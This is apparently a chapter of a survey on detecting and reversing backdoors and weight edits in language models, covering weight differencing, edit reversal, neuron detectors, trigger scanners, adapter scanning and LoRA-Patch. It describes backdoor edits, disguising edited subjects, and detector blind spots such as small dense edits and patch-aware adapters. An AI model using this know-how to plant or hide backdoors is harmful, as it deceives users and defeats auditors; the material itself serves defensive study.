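Anyone with a trusted reference checkpoint can easily tell whether a model's weights have changed, but working out what the change does is harder. Without a reference, a defender has only the suspect file to examine, and published methods for this miss some edits and raise many false alarms.

### File digests and signatures

A file digest, or checksum, reveals even a one-bit edit, but not the edit's size, location or purpose. It also changes if someone edits only a note in the file's header.

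Separate digests for each matrix narrow the search. The one-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B would change the digests of three matrices in the last layer, and the dense edit to SmolLM3-3B would change one.

Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing a signed record of a model's origin, earlier versions and later fine-tuning. They point out that a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the model is safe.

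### Subtracting the weights

Subtracting the reference from the suspect copy gives the weight difference $\Delta$, and its nonzero entries show where the change is. To find its rank, a program splits $\Delta$ into rank-one pieces:

$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the $v_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$, called singular values, measure the size of each piece, and the rank is the number of them that are nonzero. A rank-one edit has one nonzero singular value, while a merged rank-16 adapter has up to 16 in each matrix.

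Rounding adds many small singular values, but they rarely hide an edit. In the earlier matrix, with 4,096 rows, 14,336 columns and entries of about 0.02, a rank-one edit with a relative norm of 0.5 percent has a singular value of about 0.77. If bfloat16 rounding errors behave like independent noise, their largest singular value is about 0.0065.

The same edit is much harder to see without subtracting the original weights. If the original entries were random numbers of this size, the matrix's 4,096 singular values would lie between about 1.1 and 3.7, all larger than the edit's. Real weight matrices are not random, but an edit that stands out in the difference can still be hard to notice in the edited matrix.

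### Copies that are supposed to differ

Many model copies on public hubs differ from the original for legitimate reasons. If someone fine-tuned a model and also edited it, its difference from the original is the sum of both changes. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking for neurons that stand out, because fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while their backdoor changes a few weight vectors a lot.

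A dense low-rank edit is harder to separate from fine-tuning. If someone merges a harmless rank-16 adapter into a weight matrix and adds a rank-one edit, the difference from the original matrix has rank at most 17. The singular values don't show which of these directions, if any, is malicious. If the backdoor is in the adapter itself, there is no extra direction to find.

Quantization adds more noise than ordinary rounding. In the 8-bit format with a step of 0.0016, the largest singular value of the rounding errors would be about 0.085, still a ninth of the edit's. Coarser formats leave a smaller margin. A better check is to quantize the reference with the same program and settings and see whether the result matches the published model exactly. This requires that the publisher disclose the settings and that the program give the same output each time. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly,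 even for someone who has the data.

### What the difference reveals about an edit

A weight difference can also reveal which facts someone edited. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider a company that edits a model to erase private information. Someone who has both versions of the model wants to know what the company erased. Sun and colleagues note that auditors could use the same method to check what an update is for.

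Their method reverses part of the ROME formula. That formula multiplies the key $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$, where $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys, so multiplying the difference by $C$ brings the key back:

$$\Delta C = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Every row of $\Delta C$ is a multiple of the key. In the two-dimensional example with correlated neurons, the edit's row vector was $(1, -0.5)$. Multiplying it by $C$ gives $(0.75, 0)$, which points the same way as the edited key, $(1, 0)$.

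When someone edits many facts at once, the rank of the difference normally equals the number of facts, and the rows of $\Delta C$ are combinations of the edited subjects' keys. Sun and colleagues take a list of candidate subjects, compute each one's key with the original model, and rank the candidates by how closely their keys fit these rows. After batches of 100 edits to GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they identified 94 to 99 percent of the edited subjects. A comparison of only the two models' outputs identified 43 to 96 percent.

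One way to find which statement about a subject has changed is to search for prompts on which the model's confidence in its answer has risen sharply. On CounterFact, this method ranked the right prompt first about half the time and in the top 20 at least 94 percent of the time. On zsRE, it ranked the right prompt first only 8 percent of the time for Qwen2.5.

To use this method, an investigator must know which editing technique was used and have a candidate list that includes the right subject. A backdoor's trigger can be any string, so a list of names might not contain it. The study did not test backdoors. Sun and colleagues also prove that an editor can disguise the subjects so that the structure of the difference no longer reveals them. In a test with 100 MEMIT edits, disguise moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51, which is almost the best possible, to 394, and the edits worked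 as well as before. Even after disguise, the subtraction shows that someone changed the weights.

Researchers have also detected the effects of ordinary fine-tuning by comparing a model with its original. In 2025, Minder and colleagues reported that differences in activations between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its original can reveal the subject of the training, even when the models process unrelated text. The same year, Zhong and Raghunathan reported that the strongest singular directions of a weight difference often correspond to newly learned behaviors. A defender can watch for inputs that activate those directions, without knowing the trigger in advance.

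### Tracing and reversing edits without the original matrix

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a single edited fact from the edited matrix alone. They placed 600 matrices with known ROME edits in the model, one at a time, and always used the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained one layer of the model to output the new answer that each edit had implanted, then tested the model on edits not used in training.

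The reversal test split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and removed the strongest ones, because the edit was expected to be among them. This table gives the results for ROME edits, with 15 pieces removed in the reversal test.

| Model | New answer identified (%) | For unfamiliar kinds of fact (%) | Original answer restored (%) | New answer still given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
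| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

The best reversal result was 94.5 percent, for GPT-2 XL with 11 pieces removed, though the conference abstract of *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gives 93 percent. These figures cover only the next token after the prompt. Reversal also left some other changes in the newer models. In Qwen2.5, the KL divergence from the original model on the edited prompts fell from 8.99 to 1.53, while in GPT-2 XL it fell from 6.04 to 0.009.

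Removing the strongest pieces works because ROME edits are often large. By the earlier calculation, a rank-one edit with a relative norm of 0.5 percent might not be among the strongest pieces. Some of the dense backdoor edits by Liu and colleagues were about this small or smaller, down to 0.29 percent, so this repair may not work on them.

The tracing method also has a practical problem. The 600 training edits were made to the same model, presumably starting from a clean copy, and a defender who has a clean copy can use that instead of the suspect one.

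Youssef and colleagues also removed strong pieces to tell edited matrices from unedited ones. They removed between zero and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations each of 100 Wikipedia passages received. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original one. In Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. These averages do not show how often a scanner based on this count would wrongly flag an unedited model.

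Removing the strongest pieces changes the whole matrix. A later paper, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), aims to reverse only one chosen edit. It says a reversal must restore the model's original behavior as well as remove the new answer. It also describes an earlier detector, DEED, which classifies a given fact as edited or unedited using only the edited model, so a defender has to know which fact to check.

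### Searching for rewritten neurons

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own neuron edits that needs no reference. For every neuron in the last MLP layer, it measures the sizes of the two sets of input weights and of the output weights, and looks for a neuron with an unusual combination of sizes. It also uses three other measurements to look for patterns that their editing method tends to leave, such as an output vector that strongly favors one token.

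The detector was fitted on 151 of 217 checkpoints, 114 of them edited and 103 unedited public ones, and tested on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). With only the measurements of size, it caught as many edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 10 clean ones.

The 114 edited checkpoints were all variants of three models with two triggers each, so the training set probably contained checkpoints very similar to most of the test cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on edits made by another method or to another model. The detector examines individual neurons in one layer, so it would probably miss a dense edit that slightly changes every neuron's output weights, and it cannot find an edit in a middle layer.

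Language models can also inspect checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time and up to two hours to examine its weights and run it, with no hints about the attack. Astra flagged 72.8 percent of the edited checkpoints and was undecided on the rest. It never declared any checkpoint clean, edited or unedited. Opus cleared 93.2 percent of the unedited checkpoints but also cleared 41.2 percent of the edited ones.

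### What a flag means when edits are rare

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 checkpoints with the neuron detector, and one in 1,000 has been edited. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9 percent of the flagged checkpoints would have been edited.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of checkpoints is edited, and the detector flags a share $t$ of edited and $f$ of clean ones, then

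$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged (%) | Clean checkpoints flagged (%) | Flags that are correct if 1 in 1,000 is edited (%) | If 1 in 10 is edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron detector | 91.4 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 76 |

When edits are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the share of edits caught. Astra misses more edits than the neuron detector, but its flags are over seven times as likely to be correct. The last column is closer to the situation of someone who already has reason to distrust an upload.

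These percentages are rough because the tests were small. Three false alarms in 31 clean checkpoints are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 26 percent, so the neuron detector's 0.9 percent could be between 0.4 and 4 percent. Astra's single false alarm in 103 leaves even more uncertainty. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean model in 1,000, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

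A weak flag can still help decide which files to examine more closely. If the chance that a checkpoint has been edited starts at 1 in 1,000, a negative result from the neuron detector would lower it to about 1 in 10,500, assuming the edit is of the kind the detector was built for.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with trained-in backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples. If the scanner gives such a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model often writes out some of those examples, including the trigger.

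The scanner generates 510 texts this way, using different settings for picking tokens, and collects the strings that recur. It then puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. In the model's attention, the prompt's tokens also take in little information from the trigger's tokens. The scanner scores each fragment on these three signs and returns a ranked list.

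Microsoft tested the detection method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some with backdoored adapters, and describes the false positive rate as low. The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and works less well when the outputs vary, as with insecure code. It may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

The scanner has a more basic limitation for small direct edits, because Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from training on poisoned examples. Rewriting a neuron by formula involves no such examples, so the model has none to memorize. An edit to the last MLP layer also comes after all the attention layers, so it cannot change how the model attends to a given input. The output would still become more predictable, but the scanner needs a list of candidate triggers to test for that.

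For some kinds of model, theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect every backdoor.

### Scanning adapters

Scanning an adapter is easier in one respect, because a defender who has the separate file already has the weight change. Lelle tried two ways of scanning adapters for the prompt classifier described earlier. The first puts various short openings in front of the prompts and measures how often each one changes the model's answer. The second compares the size of the adapter's changes across different matrices, without running the model.

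On 34 adapters for the smaller Qwen model, both methods could separate the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but the first did so only when its test openings resembled the trigger. Otherwise, it found 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which case applies.

The second method's performance depended heavily on the model and the adapter's rank. Its AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 1.000 on the smaller Qwen model to 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight version, where random differences between training runs had more effect than the poisoning. The cutoff chosen for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and wrongly flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. Lelle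 suggests setting a separate cutoff for each rank, which the adapter's settings file lists.

The first method's cutoff worked without adjustment on the larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B. The method still works after someone merges the adapter into the model, because it needs only the model's answers. But there were only four clean adapters for the larger Qwen model, too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

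### Repairing a model with a backdoored adapter

If the base model is trustworthy and only the adapter is suspect, the safest fix is to leave the adapter out. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress an adapter's backdoor while keeping its useful skill. The backdoors they tested made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

LoRA-Patch finds the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, first alone and then with the adapter attached. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean one did. While the model runs, the patch adds fixed vectors to the residual stream in the last eight layers, mainly pushing it along the direction found in the base model alone, without changing the weights or the adapter file.

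The results are averages over five backdoors. The first two result columns are for adapters trained on mathematics problems, and the last is for adapters trained on common-sense questions.

| Model | Attack success, before → after (%) | Mathematics accuracy, before → after (%) | Attack success with common-sense adapters, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8 → 39.0 | 72.3 → 70.3 | 73.5 → 42.0 |
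| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 → 40.2 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 75.4 → 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2 → 50.1 | 59.7 → 57.4 | 78.6 → 71.1 |

The patch did better than three other repairs, none of which lowered the backdoors' average success rate by more than about 3 points on the mathematics adapters. However, the backdoors still worked 39 to 71 percent of the time. Stronger steering lowered one backdoor's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 22.2 to 10.1 percent, but it also lowered mathematics accuracy from 72.3 to 66.3 percent. Steering the middle layers stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to zero.

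The patch is also less effective against an attacker who anticipates it. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters with the patch in mind, it reduced attack success by 21.5 percent on average, compared with 55.6 percent for ordinary ones.

Because the patch strengthens a direction associated with refusing, it may work mainly by making the model more likely to refuse any harmful request. If so, it would not help against a backdoor that makes a model misclassify reviews or issue a harmless-looking command.

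Zeng and colleagues mention an older defense that deletes neurons with little activity on ordinary text and then fine-tunes the model. This might remove the edit with little harm to the model's performance, because a rewritten neuron is designed to be inactive on such text. They did not test this.

### What benchmark scores miss

Benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model is unedited, because benchmark questions are very unlikely to contain an unusual trigger and an edit's side effects are often smaller than the normal uncertainty in a score. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 18 edits by Liu and colleagues changed scores by an average of only 0.07 points, and perplexity rose by 0.43 percent.

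Testing each class separately reveals shifts in errors that cancel out in the overall accuracy. These shifts can still be small, and legitimate fine-tuning can also cause them, so a change in errors that is uneven across classes is a reason to investigate further but does not prove tampering.

Tests with near-copies of a trigger are most useful to someone who already has a suspect phrase, for example from a scanner. They show how closely an input must match the trigger to activate the backdoor, and whether ordinary users might activate it by accident. An auditor without a suspect phrase can only try many unusual inputs. This search is easier if the backdoor leaks, meaning that it also responds to inputs that resemble the trigger, because more inputs may then reveal the behavior.

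Liu and colleagues recommend running such tests on varied text. Even then, the one-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B had so little effect on prompts without the trigger that an auditor would have to try almost the exact trigger to notice it.
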